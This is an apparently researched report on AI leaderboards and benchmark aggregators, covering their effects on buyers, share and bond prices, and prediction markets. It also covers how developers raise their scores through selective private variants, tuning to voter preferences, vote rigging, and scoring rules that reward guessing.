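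People may also exaggerate their independence, because "we run our own tests" sounds more professional than "we picked the one at the top". Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have wanted to appear competent. The venture capitalist told them that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda", but one person's strong opinion isn't evidence of how other investors behave. The interviews also predate AA-Omniscience by more than a year and cover benchmarks in general, including private ones, so they provide little evidence about aggregators in particular.

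### Would a simpler label help?

A label might be a useful compromise if full results are too complicated and headlines too crude. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Bridging the Communication Gap* by showing labels for two image-recognition models to 16 people from various companies and a university. The labels were designed like the European Union's energy labels for household appliances, with a colour-coded overall grade and ratings for accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness.

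Participants liked being able to compare models at a glance. One said it was like shopping for a washing machine. But Fischer and colleagues concluded that the labels were too technical and confusing for non-experts and too shallow for experts.

Some of the misunderstandings would also apply to an AI ranking. One participant thought "robustness" meant that the model rarely hallucinated, when it meant resistance to deliberately altered images. Others wanted to know what a green symbol meant for them in practice, or how much each rating counted towards the overall grade. Readers of a composite index face the same question about its weights.

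The evidence about non-experts is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only one of the 16 participants called themselves a beginner and four were ordinary users, while the other eleven were engineers or experts. Some comments about what non-experts would understand were guesses by people who knew much more. Fischer and colleagues also recruited participants partly through their own networks and showed them labels the team had made, which may have encouraged polite answers.

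Labels seemed to change what people paid attention to. When participants first described what they needed from AI, they talked mostly about how well it worked. With the labels in front of them, they mentioned energy use as often as accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the study had no comparison group and the interviewers asked directly about each property. But it suggests that aggregators could get more readers to consider the hallucination rate by putting it next to the overall score.

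Experiments have had mixed results on whether labels make people trust AI systems. Fischer and colleagues cite one study in which labels increased trust and another, led by one of their co-authors, that found no evidence of an increase. In the second study, the researchers suggest that a label helps most when people are undecided about a system and has little effect when they already trust or distrust it strongly.

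## Do rankings move buyers, share prices and betting markets?

People may understate how much they rely on rankings when they describe how they choose an AI model. Economists have compared benchmark scores with purchase records, which don't have this problem, and have studied how share and bond prices move when new models come out. Rankings affect betting markets directly, because betting sites pay out according to Arena's leaderboard.

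### What buyers pay for

Some of the best public sales data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account and pay by the token. OpenRouter publishes each model's price and usage. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) matched these figures to scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

Across 152 models, each extra index point went with a price about 3.9% higher. If $P$ is the price and $I$ the index score, the fitted relationship is

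$$\ln P = a + 0.039\,I$$

so a ten-point lead goes with a price about 48% higher, since $e^{0.39} \approx 1.48$.

The index score alone explained only about 10% of the variation in prices. Models with the same score could differ in price by up to a hundredfold. Whether a model was open-weight mattered much more. Open-weight models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score, partly because many hosting companies compete to run them.

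Most buyers also did not use the top models. In December 2025 the best models scored above 70, but about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went through models that scored 60 or less, and half through models that scored 44 or less. Models used for programming had the highest average score, 51, while those used for translation averaged 32.

The median had been 30 in January 2025. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis interpret the rise as firms using lower prices to buy better models, in an extract from the 2026 journal version quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

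But buyers could have raised the median without looking at an index. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. These buyers seem to have switched to their supplier's next version instead of comparing the whole market again.

Low prices and convenience could also attract customers faster than a high score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models at its release, but it gained users gradually, with no sudden switch from its rivals. Google had offered a limited version about ten days earlier, which may have blurred the effect of the full release. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model, gained a large share of usage within a week. xAI had made deals with coding apps and subsidised the price, and one popular app offered the model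 free.

Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In mid-2025, about half of the firms there used only one model in a given month, and most of the others relied on a single model for more than 90% of their usage. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so these firms had fewer alternatives than OpenRouter's customers. Still, few of them can have been switching models whenever a leaderboard changed.

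In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) looked at why closed models sell so well. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue, and cost about six times as much as open ones. Their performance advantage was modest. The open models in use averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

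In some cases the closed model was both worse and more expensive. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also did better on a coding test. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more, even though it cost $2.00 per million tokens and Qwen cost $0.18.

Nagle and Yue then estimated how much less people used open models after allowing for price and benchmark scores:

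$$\ln(\text{tokens}) = \beta_P \ln(\text{price}) + \beta_B\,\text{scores} + \beta_O\,\text{open} + \varepsilon$$

An open model got an estimated 63% to 88% less use than a comparable closed one ($\beta_O$ from about −1.0 to −2.1). The gap was not statistically significant in versions of the calculation that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models.

They also estimated that buyers worldwide could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks. That figure is very rough, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

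If published scores and prices decided every purchase, buyers would not leave savings like these untouched. Nagle and Yue list several possible reasons why they do:

- The benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in use, such as safety or a low rate of hallucination.
- A large supplier can be held responsible if something goes wrong.
- A firm that has tuned its software to one model faces costs if it moves.
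- Some buyers distrust Chinese models, or wrongly believe that an open model exposes their data.
- Others simply haven't noticed the cheaper model, or feel that nobody gets fired for choosing a famous name.

Perceived reliability could be part of several of these factors, but the sales data can't separate them. Buyers in mid-2025 also had few independent figures on reliability. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November, after the period Nagle and Yue studied. The version of the Intelligence Index that Demirer and colleagues used had no test that rewarded models for admitting they didn't know an answer. Vectara's leaderboard was available but covered only summaries. Anyone who paid extra for a dependable model was probably relying on their own trials, a colleague's advice or the supplier's reputation.

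Buyers did not clearly pay more for work where mistakes can do serious harm. In late 2025, OpenRouter users paid an average of $0.16 per million prompt tokens for legal queries and $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, so the legal figure may be a poor guide to what law firms pay.

None of this shows that a ranking caused anyone to buy a model. A better model tends to score higher, and people who try it tend to like it, so scores and sales can rise together even if no buyer reads the index. To separate the effect of a ranking from the effect of model quality, researchers would need cases where a published score changed but the model didn't, such as when an aggregator revises its index.

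### Share and bond prices around releases

Financial markets offer another kind of evidence because they react within minutes and keep exact records. Economists usually study such reactions with an event study, which compares prices just before and after a dated event with their usual course. For a share, they calculate an abnormal return for each day $t$:

$$AR_t = R_t - \hat{R}_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the share's actual return and $\hat{R}_t$ is its expected return, given how the rest of the market moved. If a share that normally moves in line with the market rises 4% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 3%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the estimated effect of the event. The estimate is reliable only if no other important news arrived in those days.

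Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, applied this method to AI releases. They first sorted companies into five groups by how closely each company's share price had followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. Then they looked at 29 releases from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they called frontier releases.

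Over the five days after a frontier release, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%. Part of this gap reflects differences unrelated to AI, such as company size or how well the shares had already been doing. After adjusting for six common patterns of this kind, Borri and colleagues put the gap at 0.9%. That result is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a gap at least as large up to one time in ten. The response to 36 releases from other developers was weaker.

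The timing also makes the result hard to interpret. The gap eventually reached about 3.5%, but it began to open before the release, and roughly half of it seems to have come by then. Traders may have heard rumours, or developers may have released models when AI-exposed shares were rising anyway. The most exposed shares also outperformed in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% across all weeks.

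These "exposed" companies are not necessarily AI developers. The large US company with the highest exposure was AppLovin, which helps mobile apps sell advertising, and the average exposure of high-technology companies was close to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during the study, so the study could not measure how investors valued the companies at the top of the rankings.

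Bond prices could reveal broader expectations about AI's economic effects. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at today's price and holding it until it is repaid. Long-term yields may rise if people expect AI to speed up economic growth, because they then have less reason to save and firms have more reason to borrow.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied how US government bond yields moved before and after 47 AI model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. From 15 trading days before a typical closed release to 15 days after it, long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points). They rose by about the same amount around a typical open release. When Björkegren combined the two kinds, the effect was close to zero.

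Many of these 31-day windows overlap, so Björkegren also estimated all the releases together. In the simplest version, the change in yield on day $t$ is

$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \sum_{s=-15}^{15} \alpha_s N_{t,s} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\mu$ is the usual daily drift, $N_{t,s}$ is the number of releases for which day $t$ falls $s$ days after the release (or before it, if $s$ is negative), and $\alpha_s$ is the extra movement that goes with each one. Adding up the $\alpha_s$ gives the total effect of a release. With separate estimates for open and closed models, 30-year yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones, though the evidence for the rise was weaker.

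The windows overlap heavily. Forty-seven windows of 31 days add up to 1,457 days, but the period has only about 700 trading days, so the average day falls in about two windows. The size of the falls is also suspicious, because 24 falls of 10 basis points would add up to 2.4 percentage points, a very large change for bonds that yield a little over 4%. Björkegren acknowledges that release dates could coincide with market movements that have other causes.

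Björkegren also compared models with high and low Arena scores, and models close to the best of their time with those further behind. Neither comparison showed a meaningful difference in how bond yields moved. Of all these results, these two comparisons come closest to testing rankings, and at first sight they suggest that investors don't care about rankings.

However, Björkegren took the scores from a copy of the leaderboard dated 4 August 2025, so the score for a model released in 2023 reflects votes cast long after the bond prices it is compared with. The comparison also divides fewer than 50 releases into two groups, so it could easily miss a modest effect. And it measures interest rates across the whole economy, which a few points on Arena would hardly move even if every investor in AI companies watched the site.

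Both studies measure what happens around model releases, not ranking changes. On release day, investors learn the model's price and the developer's own test results, and many can try the model. An aggregator's score is only part of this news and may not appear until later. Borri and colleagues also defined a frontier release by who made the model, so a disappointing model from Meta would count but a leading one from xAI would not. No one seems to have run an event study of ranking changes.

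### The fall in Nvidia's value

On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a one-day record. Pardasani and Singh (2026) say in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* that unverified benchmark claims by the Chinese developer DeepSeek triggered the panic. DeepSeek had reported that its R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

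Pardasani and Singh assert this cause without testing it, and the scores alone can't explain the fall. The competition's two exam papers have 30 problems in total, so a lead of 0.6 percentage points equals about a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek had also released R1 on 20 January, a week before the fall, although investors may have needed time to understand what it meant.

DeepSeek's claim about cost was probably at least as important as its ranking. The company said it spent less than $6 million on training, using chips limited by US export controls. If developers can build a leading model with so little hardware, they may buy fewer of Nvidia's chips, regardless of which model ranks one place higher.

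The scores still mattered, because investors would not have worried about a cheaply trained model that performed badly. But they had the scores, the cost claim and a model they could download and try, and a single day's fall can't show how much each contributed. The scores also came from the developer, so even if this case shows that benchmark results can move markets, it doesn't show whether an aggregator's results do.

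### Shares that rose alongside a ranking

Hong Kong offers better cases because two developers of large AI models, Zhipu and MiniMax, are listed there. News reports have sometimes linked a jump in Zhipu's share price to its place in a ranking. The table compares two days when this happened with two other days when the news was mainly about something else.

| Date in 2026 | Zhipu's shares | Ranking cited near the top of the article | Other news |
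|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Jumped sharply | None | Launch of GLM-5; new models from rivals; Chinese premier urged wider use of AI |
| 13 May | Up 36.9% | GLM-5.1 first among open models | Reports of a huge fundraising by Anthropic |
| 15 June | Up 32.8% | None | Launch of GLM-5.2; US order to suspend top American models overseas |
| 22 June | Up as much as 42% in the morning | GLM-5.2 second for front-end web development | US order and launch one week earlier |

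The May ranking came from Artificial Analysis. GMT Eight's *Hong Kong AI Stocks Surge on Anthropic Fundraising and Benchmark Results* (2026) attributed that day's rise to the ranking and to reports that Anthropic was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation above $900 billion. If investors would pay that much for Anthropic, they might also value other developers more highly.

As a rough comparison, MiniMax's shares rose 18.5% the same day, although its model had not come first. If the Anthropic news lifted both companies equally, the ranking could account for the other 18 or so percentage points of Zhipu's rise. But Zhipu's shares may react more strongly to any good news about AI, and its investors may have had other reasons to buy that day.

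Zhipu's shares rose by about a third on 15 June, nearly as much as they had in May, without any prominent mention of a ranking. A large jump alone therefore does not show that a ranking moved the price. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026) linked the June rise to the new model and noted that the release coincided with the US order, which could have pushed foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. Invezz's *China AI stocks surge as new models launch* (2026) also reported several causes for a rally in February, including government support for AI.

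The 22 June rise looks like the strongest case, because the opening of the story mentions no new launch or government order. In *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*, Chang and Feng attribute the rise to investors' optimism about the company's competition with American rivals. Their subheading mentioned that GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena, behind Claude Fable 5. The ranking may have caused some of the optimism, or the newspaper may just have used it as an illustration. Investors may also still have been reacting to the previous week's news.

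Cases like these are also a biased sample, because reporters look for a reason when a share price jumps and can easily find a new ranking, but have nothing to report when a company rises in a ranking and its share price doesn't move. A fair test would list every date on which an aggregator moved a Zhipu or MiniMax model up or down, exclude those with a release or other major news, and measure the abnormal return on the rest.

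### Betting on the "best AI model"

On the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts on which AI model or company will be "best" at the end of a month. A share in an outcome pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price is a rough estimate of the probability. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Polymarket's prices on 24 November 2026 implied a 97.25% chance that Google would win that month and a 1.45% chance that Anthropic would.

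"Best" here means first on Arena's text leaderboard at a set hour. The rules for December 2026 are:

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What a trader picks | A company | A named model |
| When the site checks | 31 December, noon Eastern time | 31 December, 10 a.m. Eastern time |
| Leaderboard | Text, without style control | Text, without style control |
| What decides the winner, in order | Rank, Arena score (unrounded if necessary), alphabetical order of companies | Best plausible rank, Arena score, number of votes, earlier release |

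Because both sites use the leaderboard without style control, long, heavily formatted answers can still help a model win.

Under the tie rules, the model with the highest Arena score wins in practice. No other model's margin of error can lie entirely above the top scorer's, so the top scorer always ranks first or joint first, and its higher score breaks any tie. The entire payout can therefore depend on a score difference that Arena treats as too small to separate two models.

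According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, Polymarket's November 2025 contract paid out on the company with the highest Arena score and broke ties alphabetically, so Google would have beaten xAI in a tie. Polymarket now uses unrounded scores, which makes a tie very unlikely.

The same ranking can also settle bets differently on the two sites. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard with 1,539 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,528. By Arena's formula, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes between the two models. If that order held, a Polymarket trader who chose Google would win, while a Kalshi trader who chose Argon would lose the whole stake. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so every contract settled as "no".

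Polymarket's volume has varied a lot:

| Month | Winning company | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | $7.5 million |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million |

DeFi Rate's monthly figures from August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million in trades on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. These totals count a share every time someone trades it, so the amount at risk at any moment is much smaller.

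The contracts reward anyone who can predict the ranking, including people with inside information. A developer's staff may know that a strong model is coming before the deadline, and Arena's staff may know how the latest votes are going before the public leaderboard changes. Learning this even slightly early is useful. If the leaderboard changed between 10 a.m. and noon on 31 December, the two sites could settle on different winners.

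Traders already suspect insiders of betting on model release dates, a market related to betting on the Arena ranking. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts together made more than $13,000 in December 2025 after betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Some accounts would have won by luck alone, but more companies have since made sure their rules against trading on confidential information also cover prediction markets.

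The contracts also give people a reason to influence the ranking. Members of the public cast Arena's votes, so a trader with a large position could try to manipulate them. Long shots offer the largest payoffs relative to the stake. On one of the November 2025 contracts, a trader bought 35,000 "yes" shares for $35, which would have paid $35,000 if the company it covered had come first.

A company whose shares cost a tenth of a cent is usually far behind, however, and would need a great many votes to catch up. Manipulation makes more sense when two companies are almost level. Their shares might then cost about 50 cents each, and a shift of two or three points could double a trader's money. The size of the market limits the profit, since a trader who buys heavily pushes up the price. On Kalshi, trading totaled less than $100,000 in all of October 2026.

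If rankings affect share prices even slightly, developers and their shareholders could gain far more from a few Arena points than bettors could. Zhipu's market value passed $128 billion on 22 June, and at that value a 1% rise in its share price is worth about $1.3 billion. That is more than six times the total that traders staked on Polymarket's monthly contracts in 15 months, counting repeated trades.

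## How do developers optimise for rankings?

A developer that might gain billions from a better rank has good reason to try to raise its score. It can improve the quality that the test measures, for instance by training a model to recognise when it doesn't know something. It can also fit the model to the test, so that the model does better on the test's questions, or with its voters, than on similar work elsewhere. Or it can select what the public sees, by trying many versions or settings and publishing the best result.

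Only real improvement helps users, but a higher leaderboard score doesn't show whether a model has really improved. The ways of raising a score also overlap, since training a model on questions people typed into Arena may make it more helpful in general and also teach it what Arena's voters like.

Developers' scores sometimes depend on the test conditions they choose. Reiter (2025) reports that when Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, on OpenAI's o1 model, the scores were much lower than those OpenAI had reported, because OpenAI had altered the benchmark. Reiter thinks OpenAI could perhaps justify the change, but that it made comparison with other systems meaningless. An aggregator that runs every model under the same conditions prevents this problem, which is a large part of its value, but it can't prevent every other way of optimising for rankings.

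### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of them, listed on Arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed this was the model Meta had released to the public. When they tried the public version, they found that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had favoured.

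Arena responded that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the public version of the model to its site. That version ranked well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AINews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*.

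Meta broke no explicit rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena allowed customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But readers were not told that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download. Meta had tuned one version to voters' preferences and chosen that version's score for the leaderboard. The gap between the two versions' rankings suggests that such tuning can raise a model many places, though outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from style alone.

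### What an audit of Arena found

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena that covered about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. By then, people were using Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025).

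Several of the researchers, including the first author, work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models to voters less often than rival closed models.

The most serious problem Singh and colleagues found was that a developer could privately test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels, see how they scored, and publish only the one it liked best. From a sample of about 5,800 battles in early 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. They found none from academic laboratories.

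Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said large companies submitted more variants because they built more models. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

However, the same reply included a promise to "explicitly state" in a future policy that developers could test several variants, so the earlier text may not have been clear. A rule that applies equally to everyone still favours a company with 27 versions to test.

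### The best of 27

Testing many variants raises the published score even if none of them is better than the others. Every Arena score contains some luck, because it depends on which prompts and voters a model happens to get. Suppose a developer submits $N$ equally good variants with true score $\theta$, and the luck in each measured score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the highest of the $N$ scores will on average be

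$$\theta + k_N\,\sigma$$

where $k_N$ grows slowly with the number of variants. For 27 variants it is almost exactly 2.

The size of $\sigma$ depends on the number of votes, $n$. In an even match, one Arena point changes the expected share of votes by about 0.14 percentage points, and the measured share has a standard error of $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. So $\sigma$ is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ Arena points, ignoring ties and uncertainty about the opponents' scores.

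| Equally good variants | $k_N$ | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 13-point gain would be almost twice the gap between the top two text models in November 2026, and half the gap between first and tenth.

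Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger effect than Arena did. The main text of their revised audit reports that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points in a simulation, while a summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants. Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the rough figure of 14 in the table.

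Much of this gap comes from the two sides simulating different things. Arena simulated identical variants, and it objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that Singh and colleagues mixed luck with real differences between variants. Arena sees nothing wrong with a developer using its site to find out which variant is really better.

Choosing the model version that wins on Arena is harmless if voters prefer it because it makes fewer mistakes, since users elsewhere benefit too. But if voters prefer it for its emojis, the developer has fitted its product to Arena, even without training anything. The Llama 4 episode shows that this is a real risk, but one case can't show how common it is.

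Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a developer that can publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. This gap is about twice its standard error, so it was probably not due to chance alone.

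The part of a gain that comes from luck shrinks as new votes come in. If Arena pooled the 3,000 votes behind a 13-point gain with 3,000 new ones, about 6 points of the gain would remain. By then, many news stories about the launch would already have appeared.

### Unequal data and the training experiment

Arena's prompts are also valuable to developers because they show what voters ask. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google could take part in as much as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a startup, exceeded 3.3%.

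Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not the 8.8% it thought the audit had claimed. The audit's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, whose makers share more than the trained parameters. Adding open-weight models brings the audit's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

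Old prompts help developers prepare for new ones because visitors often submit the same or similar prompts. Among 197,217 conversations that Cohere received from Arena, about 20% of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates of others from the same month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They gave each the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the exam-style knowledge test.

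| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26 percentage points, which the audit reports as a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that anyone could gain 112% on Arena itself. The objection is fair, although the audit notes that rankings on ArenaHard and Arena have matched very closely.

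It is harder to say whether the trained models were better or only better fitted to the test. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the Arena data didn't improve general knowledge. But MMLU uses multiple-choice questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on users' open questions to help much with those. A test on real users' prompts from another site would have separated the two explanations better. The experiment shows that Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like prompts, and some developers had far more of that data than others.

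### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers get private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No stated limit beyond the site's capacity |
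| Retire the same share of closed and open models | No such rule |
| Choose match-ups that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The recommendations that Arena has not adopted include the two that deal most directly with selection: publishing every score and limiting variants. In its first reply, Arena instead promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. Arena introduced the label in September 2025 as "preliminary", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label now covers any model that a developer tested anonymously before release, but the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes, without specifying a number.

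Since July 2025, Arena has also limited how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. It gives less weight to frequent match-ups, so appearing more often no longer helps a model in the ranking calculation, though its developer still collects more prompts.

Another rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

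In April 2026, an earlier version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) for a public model. A developer could have used this to adjust the model's style for voters. The current policy no longer mentions this option. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also used to offer developers up to 20% of the votes from a private test. The current policy says that Arena shares conversations to help developers improve their models, but it doesn't give a percentage.

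### How few votes can change a ranking

Someone could also raise a model's rank by casting dishonest votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one simulation, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places, compared with one place after about 27,000 ordinary votes.

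Min and colleagues warned Arena about vote rigging in September 2024, and found that the defences they tested were not enough. A year later, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Outsiders don't know how well this works against a careful attacker. The simulation shows that rigging is possible, but it isn't evidence that any developer has done it.

First place can also depend on a few honest votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough. Both were losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those two votes, that version moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

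| Ranking | Removals needed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The basketball result also shows that this fragility isn't unique to AI, since any ranking with two nearly equal leaders will have it. MT-bench may have been more robust because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions, though it also ranked only six models.

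The result undermines the importance of ranking first. Two odd votes could make two nearly tied versions of GPT-4 swap places, and a developer would gain a headline without changing anything.

### When does a guess pay?

Benchmarks with an answer key can give developers an incentive to build models that guess. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that models make things up partly because most tests reward guessing.

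Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with a model's first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

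Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But tests that count only correct answers favour guessing, so a developer that uses them to choose between models will tend to choose models that guess when unsure.

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the scoring rule. Let $q$ be the chance that a guess is right, and ignore partially correct answers. If only accuracy counts, a guess gains $q$ points on average and loses none, so the model should always guess. With the net score, a guess gains $q$ points and loses $1-q$ on average, so the model should guess only when $q$ is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost only half a point, the threshold would be about 33%.

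Version 5 of the Intelligence Index works differently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the weight and the hallucination component 5%. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy, $h$ its hallucination rate and $N$ the number of questions. Compared with abstaining, a right answer adds $1/N$ to accuracy. It also leaves fewer failed questions to divide by, which raises the hallucination rate by about $h/(N(1-a))$. A wrong answer raises the rate by $1/(N(1-a))$. With the weights included, a guess pays when

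$$10q > 5\cdot\frac{qh+(1-q)}{1-a}$$

which is the same as

$$q > \frac{1}{1+2(1-a)-h}$$

For a model whose accuracy and hallucination rate are both 50%, the threshold is 67%. It rises as a model guesses more. Based on the October 2026 figures, the threshold is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, so Opus would have gained from declining many of the questions it guessed at.

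Under this formula, a model with high accuracy can lose points by answering more questions correctly. The invented model C from earlier got 800 of 1,000 questions right, got 120 wrong and abstained on 80, which earned it 10 index points. If C learned the answers to 40 of the questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 84%. Its hallucination rate would also rise, from 60% to 75%, because the same 120 wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Its total would fall to 9.65 points. Whenever $h$ is greater than $2(1-a)$, replacing an abstention with a correct answer lowers the score.

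The previous version of the index discouraged guessing even more. It gave the two components equal weights of 6.25%, according to VentureBeat, so the threshold for the model with both figures at 50% would have been 100%.

One strict test may not change much, however. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the main benchmarks still penalise abstention, and they want those benchmarks to change their scoring. In the Intelligence Index, for example, HLE-Diamond has 10% of the weight and gives credit only for correct answers, so a model can only lose points by declining any of its 1,000 very hard questions. A model would get the highest total by abstaining when it is told that mistakes are penalised, as it is before every AA-Omniscience question, and guessing the rest of the time.

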